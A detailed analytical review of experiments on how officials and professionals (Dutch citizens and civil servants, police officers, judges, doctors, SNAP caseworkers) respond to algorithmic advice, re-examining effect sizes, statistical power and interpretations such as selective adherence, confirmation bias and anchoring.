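In their second and third studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc randomly gave the teacher with the lowest score either a Dutch or a Moroccan-Dutch surname. People of Moroccan descent face negative stereotypes in the Netherlands, and a poor score for a teacher with a Moroccan-Dutch name would fit them. If respondents adhere selectively, more of them should dismiss that teacher than one with a Dutch name and the same file. Because the names were assigned at random, a difference cannot come from the teachers' records, whereas it could with Green and Chen's defendants.

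| Respondents | Dutch surname | Moroccan-Dutch surname | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 points | 1.11 |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 points | 2.24 |
| Citizens, both sources | 8.6% | 12.3% | +3.7 points | 1.50 |
| Civil servants, both sources | 8.3% | 5.0% | −3.3 points | 0.57 |

The percentages are the shares of respondents who followed the score and dismissed the teacher. The odds ratios in the first two rows were calculated from these percentages. The figures for citizens cover the 792 respondents of Dutch descent in the March 2020 study, and those for civil servants cover 1,203 respondents in February 2021.

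Citizens were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name. If each group of teachers received 10,000 wrong low scores, that would mean about 370 more dismissals of Moroccan-Dutch teachers than of Dutch-named teachers with identical files. In the experiment, though, the difference was about 15 people (49 who followed the score against 34), assuming the groups were of equal size.

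The difference is statistically significant under a one-sided test but not under a two-sided test. A two-sided test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction, and here it gives p = .083, above the usual threshold of .05. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the predicted direction, which halves the figure to p = .042. Researchers may use a one-sided test when theory gives a clear prediction, as it did here. But choosing it means deciding in advance to disregard a result in the opposite direction, and the next study produced one.

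The finding also became weaker when the researchers took into account manipulation checks, which are questions that test whether respondents noticed the detail the experiment varied, in this case the surname. A real effect should normally be at least as strong among people who noticed the name, although leaving out the other respondents also makes the sample smaller.

The study was too small for a firm answer. It would have needed about 1,070 people in each group, rather than about 400, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 8.6 to 12.3 per cent with a two-sided test. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.95 to 2.4, so among citizens the name may have had no effect, or it may have more than doubled the odds of a wrongful dismissal.

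### Did the algorithm make the stereotype effect worse?

The gap between the two surnames was 1.0 point when an algorithm produced the score and 6.7 points when consultants did. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had suspected that software gives people cover to act on a prejudice, which would have made the gap wider with the algorithm.

Chance could easily explain this difference, called an interaction, between the gaps (p = .147). If the four groups were equal in size, with about 198 people each, the algorithm's gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 points narrower to about 3 points wider than the consultants' gap. To detect a difference of 5.7 points reliably, the study would have needed almost 900 people per group.

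Most of the interaction comes from the teacher with the Dutch surname. Respondents dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher about equally often whichever source gave the low score (11.6 and 12.9 per cent), but they dismissed the Dutch-named teacher less often when the score came from the consultants (6.2 per cent) than when it came from the algorithm (10.6 per cent). In groups of 198, that is about 12 people against 21, so a few different answers would have changed the pattern.

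The study offers at most suggestive evidence that citizens follow a low score more readily when it fits an ethnic stereotype, and that evidence comes mainly from respondents whose scores were attributed to human consultants. The gap is statistically clear under the consultants and unclear under the algorithm, but this does not establish that the two gaps differ. The data therefore do not show that algorithms protect minorities from prejudice, or that they give people more licence to discriminate than a human adviser would.

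The American experiments cannot fill this gap, because Green and Chen had no human-expert comparison.

### Why did the civil servants go the other way?

Civil servants dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often than the Dutch-named teacher (5.0 against 8.3 per cent; odds ratio 0.57, approximate interval 0.36 to 0.91, p = .020). On a two-sided test, this reversal is clearer than the original effect among citizens, but it is based on only about 30 and 50 dismissals in groups of equal size.

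The two groups of respondents followed the score about equally often when the teacher had a Dutch surname, at 8.6 and 8.3 per cent. When the surname was Moroccan-Dutch, 12.3 per cent of citizens and 5.0 per cent of civil servants followed the score. If civil servants had simply read the files more carefully or trusted scores less, they should have followed the score less often than citizens for both surnames, so the cause probably has something to do with ethnicity. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a difference this large between the two odds ratios would arise about four times in 1,000 if the surname affected both groups alike.

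Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations: professional training, socially desirable answers and the childcare benefits scandal. Civil servants learn to treat people equally, and many have experience assessing files. This training could explain why they showed no prejudice against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. It explains the reversal less well, because equal treatment would produce equal rates. For the rate to be lower for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than for the Dutch-named teacher, some respondents must have given the minority teacher extra protection.

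Some respondents could have adjusted their answers to appear unprejudiced. The researchers recruited the civil servants through a panel with links to the government, and people may answer more carefully when they associate a survey with their employer. Respondents could also have guessed the study's purpose fairly easily from the Moroccan-Dutch surname in a case about dismissal. Citizens could have guessed it too, but they had less reason to worry about how they appeared. Giving the same case to civil servants through a commercial panel could test this explanation.

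The scandal fits the timing and direction of the result. The regulator published its findings on the tax authority's use of nationality between the two surveys. An official who had followed the news might well distrust a low score for someone with a Moroccan-Dutch name, given how the tax authority's model had treated foreign nationals. In that case the reversal would be a sensible response to a known fault in government software rather than a bias in favour of minorities.

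These data cannot separate the effect of the scandal from the other explanations, because all the civil servants answered after it and through the same panel. But the explanation matters in practice. Training would presumably affect real decisions as well as survey answers, and its effect should last. Awareness of a scandal would also affect real decisions, but the effect could fade. If the respondents were mainly trying to look good, the survey is weak evidence of how they treat a file that nobody else will read.

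### Following the advice or discriminating without it

The results for citizens and civil servants share another problem. In both studies, the teacher whose surname varied always had the lowest score, so a decision to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher could reflect either selective adherence or plain discrimination. Respondents may have trusted the score more because it fit a stereotype, or they may have preferred to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever the scores were.

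A comparison with respondents who see no scores is missing. Suppose that 9 per cent of respondents dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when the surname is Dutch and 13 per cent when it is Moroccan-Dutch, and that another group reads the same files without scores.

| | Dutch surname | Moroccan-Dutch surname | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With scores | 9% | 13% | 4 points |
| Without scores, if people discriminate anyway | 3% | 7% | 4 points |
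| Without scores, if people adhere selectively | 3% | 3% | 0 points |

If people discriminate regardless of the score, the score raises the dismissal rate by 6 points for both surnames, and the 4-point gap between them existed before anyone saw a score. If people adhere selectively, the score raises the rate by 6 points for the Dutch surname and 10 for the Moroccan-Dutch one, which creates the gap. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's studies contain only the first row of this table, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

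A no-advice condition that also varies the surname would separate them. It would need a large sample, because very few people in any group dismiss the teacher. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 4-point difference in the example, a researcher would need about 1,240 people in each of four groups, or nearly 5,000 in all. Comparing the algorithm with the consultants does not help, because respondents saw scores in both conditions.

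Researchers could also vary the surname and the score independently, so that the Moroccan-Dutch teacher sometimes has the best score. If respondents adhere selectively, they should be less willing to follow the scores in those cases, because a good score for that teacher contradicts the stereotype. If they mainly want to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, some will do so even when both the evaluation and the score are good.

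Green and Chen's experiments come closer to a solution, because other participants judged the same defendants without seeing the score. Their unaided estimate, c, already includes any harsher view of black defendants that participants held, so the influence measure covers only what the score added. But unlike the Dutch studies, the American studies did not randomly assign ethnicity. An experiment with both features would show more clearly whether advice itself creates a gap between groups.

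Taking the software away will not protect people from officials who discriminate with or without a score. But if officials discriminate only when a score seems to justify it, the software contributes to the discrimination even when its errors fall equally on all groups.

### How later accounts describe the result

The first version of the paper, *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, appeared on 3 March 2021 and contained only the two studies of citizens, which found that people adhere selectively to advice about minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc added the civil servants in a later version, so readers of the first could not have known that the result did not hold for officials.

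Some summaries still omit that the result reversed among civil servants. The entry on Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in one online reading list on human–AI interaction mentions three studies, the largest with 1,345 participants, and reports only that participants selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The researchers' own conference abstract, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, also leaves out the civil servants, describing the earlier study as a demonstration of selective adherence "among Dutch participants". The abstract lists that study as still under review, so they may have written it before they had the civil-servant results. In the follow-up, they planned to repeat the experiment and make some respondents accountable for their decisions.

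The third study is more relevant here than the second because its respondents were officials. These experiments do not support the claim that officials selectively follow scores that fit ethnic stereotypes. But the third study is a single survey taken at an unusual moment, so it does not show that Dutch officials are free of ethnic bias when they use advice.

### Nationality and gender in hiring and lending

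The European Commission has since published a larger experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany decided whom to hire or whom to give a loan. Some received recommendations from a "generic" AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. Some decided without any AI, a comparison that the teacher experiment lacked.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their review did not remove the discrimination. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) stresses that the participants largely ignored the AI's advice. The two accounts are compatible because people who pay little attention to either system will follow both at similar rates.

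Choices were less biased by gender when participants used the fair AI, but bias by nationality did not decrease. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. This is consistent with people bringing their prejudices to the decision and the software neither weakening nor strengthening their influence. The result counts against the idea that algorithmic advice makes selective adherence worse, and it agrees with the narrower gap under the algorithm among Dutch citizens, but neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

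These participants were not public officials, and banks and personnel departments differ from welfare offices in the rules they apply and in who can appeal. But they were professionals deciding about matters close to their own work, while the Dutch civil servants had to imagine themselves on a school board. People who know a field have opinions about the particular case as well as about groups of people, and the software's advice can match or contradict either kind of opinion.

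## Do officials follow advice more readily when it fits their professional judgement?

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested how Dutch police officers respond when software's advice fits or conflicts with what training and years on patrol have taught them about offenders' behaviour. The officers trusted the advice more when it agreed with their professional judgement, and the researchers concluded that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. Selten had already analysed the same data in a 2021 master's thesis, *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms*. The thesis also reports where the officers chose to go, and those choices support a weaker conclusion.

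### Two places to stop a getaway car

In May 2021, contacts in four police departments forwarded an online survey to about 400 officers with street-level experience. By early June, 152 had responded, and 124 had completed at least one case. The researchers kept all 124, including any who had paid little attention, because inattentive officers would also use a real system.

Each officer read up to three invented cases in random order: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The offenders had just fled, and the officer had to choose one of two places to intercept them. A fictitious program, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The officers first read that, in tests, the program had predicted escape routes better than a person in most cases. The researchers asked them to take its advice seriously but told them they could reject it.

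The researchers interviewed two police officers over several rounds to find out which place officers would consider sensible. In the cash-machine case, two robbers drive off to the west in a fast car. The officers explained that such robbers almost always head for the motorway. Advice to go to place A, which is close to the motorway, was therefore congruent, and advice to go to place B, which blocks the road into a neighbouring town, was incongruent. In the burglary case, the offenders flee on a scooter with a German number plate, and the congruent place is on the fastest route to the border.

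In each case, officers were randomly assigned congruent or incongruent advice, with or without an explanation. These four groups completed 294 cases. A fifth group, with 67 cases, received no advice. For this group, the program displayed only a message that the offenders were equally likely to pass either place.

### How much did the officers trust the advice?

After choosing a place, officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (complete trust). They rated, for instance, whether the program had used the correct information and given a correct recommendation.

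| Advice | Cases | Average trust, no explanation | Average trust, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruent | 162 | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Congruent | 132 | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues estimated that officers trusted advice 0.38 points less when it conflicted with their professional judgement (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = .003), after accounting for each officer answering several cases. This difference is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary.

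The gap is clear, but trust in incongruent advice was still well above the scale's midpoint of 4. ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment*, a summary by the research project behind the study, overstates this in saying that the system is "only trusted when it confirms prior judgements". The article contains a similar sentence. Average trust was 4.99 (calculated from the thesis) in the no-advice condition, where officers rated the program after it had favoured neither place. Congruent advice raised trust by about 0.3 points, and incongruent advice lowered it by about 0.1, a drop that could easily be chance.

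In another respect the experiment probably understates how selective the officers were. The researchers labelled the places in advance, so "congruent" advice contradicted any officer who privately preferred the other place. In the no-advice condition, 73 per cent chose the congruent place and 27 per cent the other one. If officers in the other groups had the same preferences, and c is their trust in advice that matches their own choice and d their trust in advice that contradicts it, then

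- 0.73c + 0.27d = 5.25 for congruent advice;
- 0.27c + 0.73d = 4.87 for incongruent advice.

This gives about 5.5 for c and 4.6 for d, so the gap for an individual officer would be about 0.8 points, twice the published figure. Average trust in contradictory advice would still be above the midpoint.

The incongruent advice may also have seemed plausible. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well the advice fit their own assessment, officers in the cash-machine case gave the incongruent advice 4.48 without an explanation and 4.16 with one. They apparently saw it as a second-best option rather than an error. The students in Skitka's simulator, by contrast, had instruments that showed the aid was wrong. None of the program's recommendations was demonstrably wrong, so the police experiment shows how officers choose between two reasonable options, but not whether they notice mistakes.

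### Where did the officers go?

Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it (p = .045), with each extra point of trust multiplying the odds by about 1.3. This link is too weak to explain why officers followed congruent advice in 86 per cent of cases but incongruent advice in only 35 per cent. In the researchers' model, the difference in average trust would raise the share who follow the advice only from about 57 per cent for incongruent advice to 59 per cent for congruent advice.

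The program did not cause most of that difference, because officers would usually have gone to the congruent place anyway. Trust might not have caused the choices either, since officers made their choice before rating their trust in the advice. An officer who had just rejected the advice may have rated it lower to be consistent.

The no-advice condition shows how much the program changed officials' decisions. Selten and colleagues left this group out of the article because it did not bear on any of their preregistered hypotheses, but it appears in the thesis. The shares below were calculated from the thesis and combine cases with and without an explanation.

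| Officers who chose the congruent place | No advice | After incongruent advice | After congruent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 50% | 52% | 69% |
| Cash-machine robbery | 78% | 68% | 93% |
| Stabbing | 92% | 75% | 95% |
| All cases | 73% (49 of 67) | 65% (106 of 162) | 86% (114 of 132) |

When advice fit officers' professional judgement, the share who went to the place that matched that judgement rose by 13 percentage points (p = .024). When advice conflicted with their judgement, the share fell by 8 points, but this change was not statistically significant (p = .258). Selten concluded that officers show confirmation bias rather than automation bias.

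That conclusion requires the first effect to be larger than the second, and the data do not establish this. An approximate test of the difference gives p = .44. The estimate for incongruent advice is also imprecise. Its odds ratio is 1.4, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.7, so the true share of officers who follow such advice could be anywhere from 22 to 50 per cent. Without advice, 27 per cent go to the same place.

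The burglary case is harder to interpret because officers evidently had no shared professional judgement for the advice to match. Without advice, they split evenly between the two places, and their ratings of how well the advice fit their own assessment did not differ significantly between congruent and incongruent advice (p = .135). In the other two cases together, incongruent advice raised the share of officers who chose the incongruent place from 14 per cent (6 of 43) to 28 per cent (31 of 110). This 14-point effect was larger than the 8-point effect of congruent advice, but neither is significant in so small a sample (p of about .07 and .11, treating all answers as independent). The clearest single result came from the stabbing case, where incongruent advice without an explanation raised the share who chose the less obvious place from 8 to 32 per cent (p = .044).

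The larger effect of congruent advice in the full sample is also weak evidence of confirmation bias, because advice can change a choice only if the officer would otherwise have chosen differently. Without advice, about 27 officers in 100 would have gone to the incongruent place, and congruent advice moved about 13 of them to the congruent one. Those 13 either gave up their own first choice to follow the program's advice or were undecided and followed it. Incongruent advice moved about 8 of the 73 who would have gone to the congruent place. The officers seem to have given up an unusual choice more readily than a conventional one, which would make sense if they were more confident in the conventional one.

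Officers in the no-advice condition had still read that the program rated both routes equally likely, which may have led some of them to treat the choice as a toss-up. If so, officers who received no information from the program would have preferred the congruent place by more than 73 to 27, so the true effect of incongruent advice would be larger than 8 points and that of congruent advice smaller than 13.

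The officers rejected most advice that contradicted their professional judgement, so they did not follow the program blindly. But the experiment was too small to show that they ignored such advice. In the two cases where officers had a clear view, the program's advice may have doubled the share who acted against that view.

### Why did the explanations make no difference?

Half of the design tested whether officers trust advice more when it comes with an explanation. Selten and colleagues kept the explanations short, non-technical and contrastive, meaning that they covered both the place the program recommended and the one it rejected.

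The explanations had no significant effect on trust (p = .328). The estimated gain was 0.13 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.40, so an effect as large as that of congruence remains possible. The effect of explanations also did not differ significantly between congruent and incongruent advice (p = .42). Officers followed incongruent advice in 36 per cent of cases without an explanation and 33 per cent with one. For congruent advice, the figures were 86 per cent without and 87 per cent with. According to Selten, the study had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect on choices only if the explanations changed the decisions of at least 15 per cent of officers.

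The wording of the explanations may partly explain the null result. In the burglary case, officers with incongruent advice read that the program had considered the recommended place because burglars often flee along quiet roads, and the other place because it was on the quickest route to Germany. It had then calculated that the first was better. This gave an officer who already expected the burglars to head for Germany no new reason to favour the quiet roads, and it repeated the best argument against the advice. The null result applies to short reasons of this kind. An explanation that showed, for instance, how often burglars on scooters had taken each route might work differently.

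### Psychologists, pathologists and doctors

The pattern in trust seen among police also appears in mental health care. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied triage, where a professional assesses how urgently a patient needs help and what kind. Mental health professionals and psychology students trained in assessment read about a patient and received a recommendation from a mock AI system. They were more inclined to trust and accept the recommendation when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgement.

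The finding on trust agrees with the police result, and it concerns people's own diagnoses rather than a view that researchers attributed to the profession. The finding on acceptance is less informative, because a psychologist can accept a recommendation that matches her diagnosis without changing her mind. The greater scepticism among self-declared experts could come from real skill or from overconfidence, and telling which would require cases with a known correct diagnosis.

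Researchers can check pathologists' estimates by counting the tumour cells in a sample. In *When two wrongs don't make a right*, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells with the help of AI. The study examined false confirmation, in which an expert makes a mistake and the AI happens to make the same one. Experts' answers were closer to the AI's recommendation when it matched their own mistaken judgement. A second opinion can therefore entrench an error it should catch. Time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency, which is unexpected because haste is usually thought to make people rely more on advice. With 28 participants, this result needs repeating.

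The police officers, psychologists and pathologists all had a view before or apart from the advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors who had no such view to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The doctors had 13 years of experience on average. An AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The classification was wrong, since in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

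The doctors got immediate feedback on sixty patients, which should have been enough to expose the error, but they generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the outcomes. In a second experiment the drug had no effect in either group, and the doctors failed to notice that too. The researchers had found the same problem among ordinary internet users in an earlier study that did not attribute the classification to an AI, so the AI label is probably not the main cause.

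Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have led participants in this experiment to believe the AI's mistaken classification, and that confirmation bias may have kept them believing it. Suppose a doctor trusts the classification and gives the drug to 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients but only 18 of the 30 others. She will see about 20 recoveries in the first group and 15 in the second, although the drug works equally well in both. If she ignores how many patients she treated in each group, the difference caused by her own decisions will seem to confirm the classification. An official without a prior view can therefore acquire one from the software and later defend it as based on their own experience.

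These doctors' situation may be closer to a newly hired caseworker's than to a veteran police officer's. The two results are compatible because the officers could compare the program's advice with what they already knew about motorways and getaway cars, while the doctors knew only what they had learned about the disease from the AI and the outcomes.

### When is it reasonable to discount advice?

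Even an unbiased officer should trust advice less when it contradicts her own judgement, and a calculation shows by how much. Suppose there are two places, an officer would pick the right one 75 per cent of the time, a program would pick it 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Write p for the officer's accuracy and q for the program's. When the two agree, the probability that they are right is

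pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 0.60 / 0.65 = 92%

When they disagree, the probability that the program is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)] = 0.20 / 0.35 = 57%

A perfectly rational officer would therefore have much less confidence in the recommendation when it contradicts her. Selten and colleagues measured a gap in trust that one would expect from biased and unbiased officers alike, so bias should show in the officer's decision instead. If the program has a 57 per cent chance of being right when it contradicts her, she should still follow it. If the program were right only 70 per cent of the time overall, that chance would be 44 per cent and she should go with her own judgement. In this simple case, she should follow whichever of the two is more accurate.

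By that rule, the officers in the experiment rejected too much advice, if they believed what they had read about the program. Without advice, they were on average only about 51 per cent certain that they had picked the offenders' route. Someone that unsure has little reason to override an adviser that usually does better. But a claim about "most cases" may not hold for cash-machine robberies, where officers have specific knowledge, and these officers had never seen the program succeed.

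The calculation also assumes that the two judgements are independent, which is false if the program was trained on police records that reflect where officers have looked for offenders in the past. Agreement between the program and an officer then adds little evidence, because the program partly reproduces the officers' own habits. An officer who treats it as independent confirmation will be too confident, especially when the advice fits her own view most closely.

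Experience can also be a poor guide to one's own accuracy. An officer who always waits by the motorway catches the robbers who use it but seldom learns which road the others took, much as the doctors learned less about patients they did not treat. Professional judgement deserves more weight where people regularly learn of their mistakes. A pathologist whose samples go to a second laboratory gets this feedback, but few caseworkers do.

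Researchers can also distinguish expertise from bias by looking at how people reach a decision instead of what they decide. Health Education England's guidance for clinicians, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, defines confirmation bias as uncritically accepting AI-derived information that agrees with the clinician's intuition. It defines "rejection bias" as rejecting, without due consideration, a recommendation that contradicts that intuition. On these definitions, an officer who thinks about the quiet road and still chooses the motorway is using expertise, and one who never considers the quiet road is biased, even though both make the same choice. The survey recorded only choices and ratings, which are not enough to distinguish these officers. Researchers could do so by recording how often people reopen the file or the map after advice that contradicts them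 and after advice that agrees with them.

Selten and colleagues see both a benefit and a danger in officers' reliance on their own judgement. Officers who weigh advice against what they know can stop some faulty recommendations, but they will probably let through errors that match their own prejudices and may reject good advice meant to correct those prejudices. If a police force patrols one neighbourhood too heavily out of habit, a program that removes this bias from its predictions will send officers elsewhere, and officers who share the habit will think its advice is wrong.

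## What have experiments with judges, caseworkers and other officials found?

In an American experiment, a risk assessment made judges harsher on a poor defendant and more lenient towards a better-off one. The experiment varied the defendant and included a group that decided without the assessment. The Dutch teacher-contract experiment varied the person in the file but had no such group, and the police experiment had one but did not vary the offender. Other officials, and professionals in similar jobs, relied heavily on advice in some experiments and generally distrusted it in others.

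### Judges sentencing a poorer and a richer defendant

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence and asked them to sentence him to probation, jail or prison. The researchers randomly varied whether he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and whether the file included an assessment of his risk of reoffending. The assessment was the same for both men, with a risk rating of moderate to high.

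*The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making*, a Palo Alto University summary that quotes the paper at length, gives the probability that a judge sent the man to jail or prison.

| | Poorer defendant | Better-off defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |
| Change | +15.4 points | −15.1 points |

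The two changes cancel out. Averaged over both defendants, about 53 per cent of judges chose incarceration both with and without the assessment. A researcher who had varied only the assessment would have reported that it had no effect on sentencing.

If the four groups were equal in size, with about 85 judges each, each change alone is only just distinguishable from chance (p of about .04 and .05). The difference between the changes, 30.5 points, is clearer (p of about .004), although the approximate interval is wide, from 10 to 51 points. The reversal held after the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, political orientation and jurisdiction. But they had not predicted it, having tentatively expected the defendant's social position to matter equally with and without the assessment. They arrived at their explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a new test.

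Their explanation is that judges consider both blame for the crime and the danger of further crimes when sentencing, and poverty affects the two in opposite ways. Hardship can reduce blame, but people tend to associate poverty with reoffending. In a survey the paper cites, eight in ten judges believed that both blame and danger should count. Without the assessment, judges may have thought mainly about blame and treated the labourer's circumstances as an excuse that the technician did not have. The assessment, which was about reoffending, turned their attention to danger, and the same circumstances then counted against him.

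Selective adherence could explain why the labourer's risk of incarceration rose, but not why the technician's fell. Judges who held a stereotype about poor offenders would have followed a worrying risk level more readily for the labourer. If they had only given the assessment less weight for the technician, his risk of incarceration would have stayed near 59.5 per cent or risen a little. The 15-point fall fits a change in the question that judges were asking better than a change in how much they trusted the assessment.

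Judges may also have counted the same facts twice, as Green and Chen's participants did with earlier arrests. Critics object that some of these instruments already use education level and neighbourhood disadvantage as risk factors.

The experiment does not show whether the reversal depended on the assessment coming from software, because no judge received the same assessment from a human expert. A probation officer's written opinion about reoffending might also have turned the judges' attention to danger. Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which the law allowed either probation or incarceration, because irrelevant details have the most influence when judges have the most discretion. They warn that the effect may not carry over to other offences or to low-risk defendants, and is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where judges meet the defendant and have a fuller file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi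 (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Does any number pull a decision?

A score may influence people partly because it is a number. People's estimates tend to move towards a figure they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Englich and colleagues showed in 2006 that even experienced legal professionals moved their sentences towards randomly generated numbers. In one of their experiments, participants produced the number themselves by throwing two dice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several other vignette experiments in which anchoring affected judges or jurors.

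Public managers are also prone to anchoring. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, which tested whether earlier findings on anchoring held in a different institutional setting. One such finding is that an employee's performance rating from last year influences this year's, whatever the employee's actual performance. The bias appeared again, although its size differed from the earlier studies, and an inexpensive exercise in which people consider the opposite view reduced it.

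Last year's rating is a weaker test than a dice roll, since a manager can reasonably treat it as evidence about the employee. But it is closer to what officials see at work, because a predicted performance score in a teacher's file is more like an old rating than a random number.

Anchoring would help to explain why officials often treat software and human experts alike, since a score of 4 out of 10 would have the same anchoring effect whether it came from a program or a consultant. Suppose a manager would rate an employee 7 unaided, 6 after seeing a program's prediction of 5, and 6.4 after seeing a 5 that she knows is random. The number alone then accounts for 0.6 points of the program's one-point effect, and her belief that the prediction is informative accounts for the other 0.4. To separate the two, researchers would need a group that sees a number it knows is meaningless. Neither the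 teacher experiment nor the American risk-score experiments had such a group.

Anchoring cannot explain the whole pattern. Most respondents in the teacher experiment disregarded the score. In the experiment with judges, identical information shifted decisions in opposite directions for the two defendants, whereas simple anchoring should have shifted both in the same direction. The evidence for anchoring is also strongest for answers on a scale, such as a rating or a number of months. It is less clear how much a number affects an official's yes-or-no decision.

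Officials can also defer heavily to people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 American study of judges who set bail, the money a defendant must pay to be released before trial. The judges claimed to consider many factors, including the charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but they appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. They may have agreed with prosecutors partly because both were reacting to the same facts. Still, if officials follow human recommendations this closely, a finding that they follow software no more closely is not very reassuring.

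### Professionals who discount any advice

People whose job is prediction may rely less on algorithms than lay people do. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers gave people advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. Lay participants relied more on the advice labelled as algorithmic when they made estimates about an image (202 people), the popularity of songs (215) and romantic matches (286). The researchers called this "algorithm appreciation". When 119 specialists in judgement and decision-making saw the materials for the last task, they predicted the opposite result.

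A later experiment in the series compared how 70 national security professionals who regularly make forecasts and 301 lay people used algorithmic advice. The professionals relied on it less, but they heavily discounted all advice, so their distrust was not specific to algorithms.

This result differs from the one among Dutch civil servants, who followed software less often than they followed consultants. The security professionals seem to have trusted themselves more than any adviser. That can be sensible for people who know their field, but it makes them less accurate whenever the adviser knows more. The study included only 70 professionals, so it is better evidence of a broad difference from lay people than of exactly how much advice they ignored. They were also making forecasts, which leave more room for strong personal opinions than questions about benefit rules do.

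### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

The largest effect of bad advice appeared in *LLMs in social services* (2026). Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme formerly known as food stamps. They are not strictly officials, because government agency staff decide the applications, but they use the same rules as the agencies and had about four years of experience on average.

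Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about invented clients, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the questions on errors that agencies make in real SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion in the style of a chatbot. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were right, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent across caseworkers.

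The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with a chatbot averaged 70 per cent, and those whose chatbot was at least 96 per cent accurate reached 76 per cent. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised the score to 57 per cent.

Wrong suggestions did considerable harm on individual questions, in an analysis of the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers received one.

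| Difficulty | Correct, no suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 30% | 85% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 22% | 79% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 13% | 68% | 17% |

The last column does not appear in the paper. It is the accuracy at which a chatbot would neither help nor harm these caseworkers. If n is their accuracy without suggestions, w after a wrong one and r after a right one, the break-even accuracy is

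(n − w) / (r − w)

For the easy questions, a chatbot must be right more than (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or 81 per cent, of the time to help. A chatbot that is right on three in four easy questions would therefore make the caseworkers less accurate on them. On hard questions, where the caseworkers did no better than guessing on their own, almost any chatbot would help.

The figures probably overstate the harm on easy questions. There were only four of these, and the researchers sorted the questions by difficulty after the experiment, using the control group's own answers. Some questions will have been classed as easy partly because the control group was lucky on them, so a new group without suggestions would probably score lower than 75 per cent. The benefit on hard questions is exaggerated in the same way, because the control group will have been unlucky on some of them.

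It is also debatable whether the caseworkers deferred too much. The researchers had asked them not to use outside help, such as a policy manual, so they could judge suggestions only from memory. Someone who knows about half the answers does well to follow a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore measured reliance on advice that users could not check, whereas in the flight simulator experiment the correct reading was on the screen.

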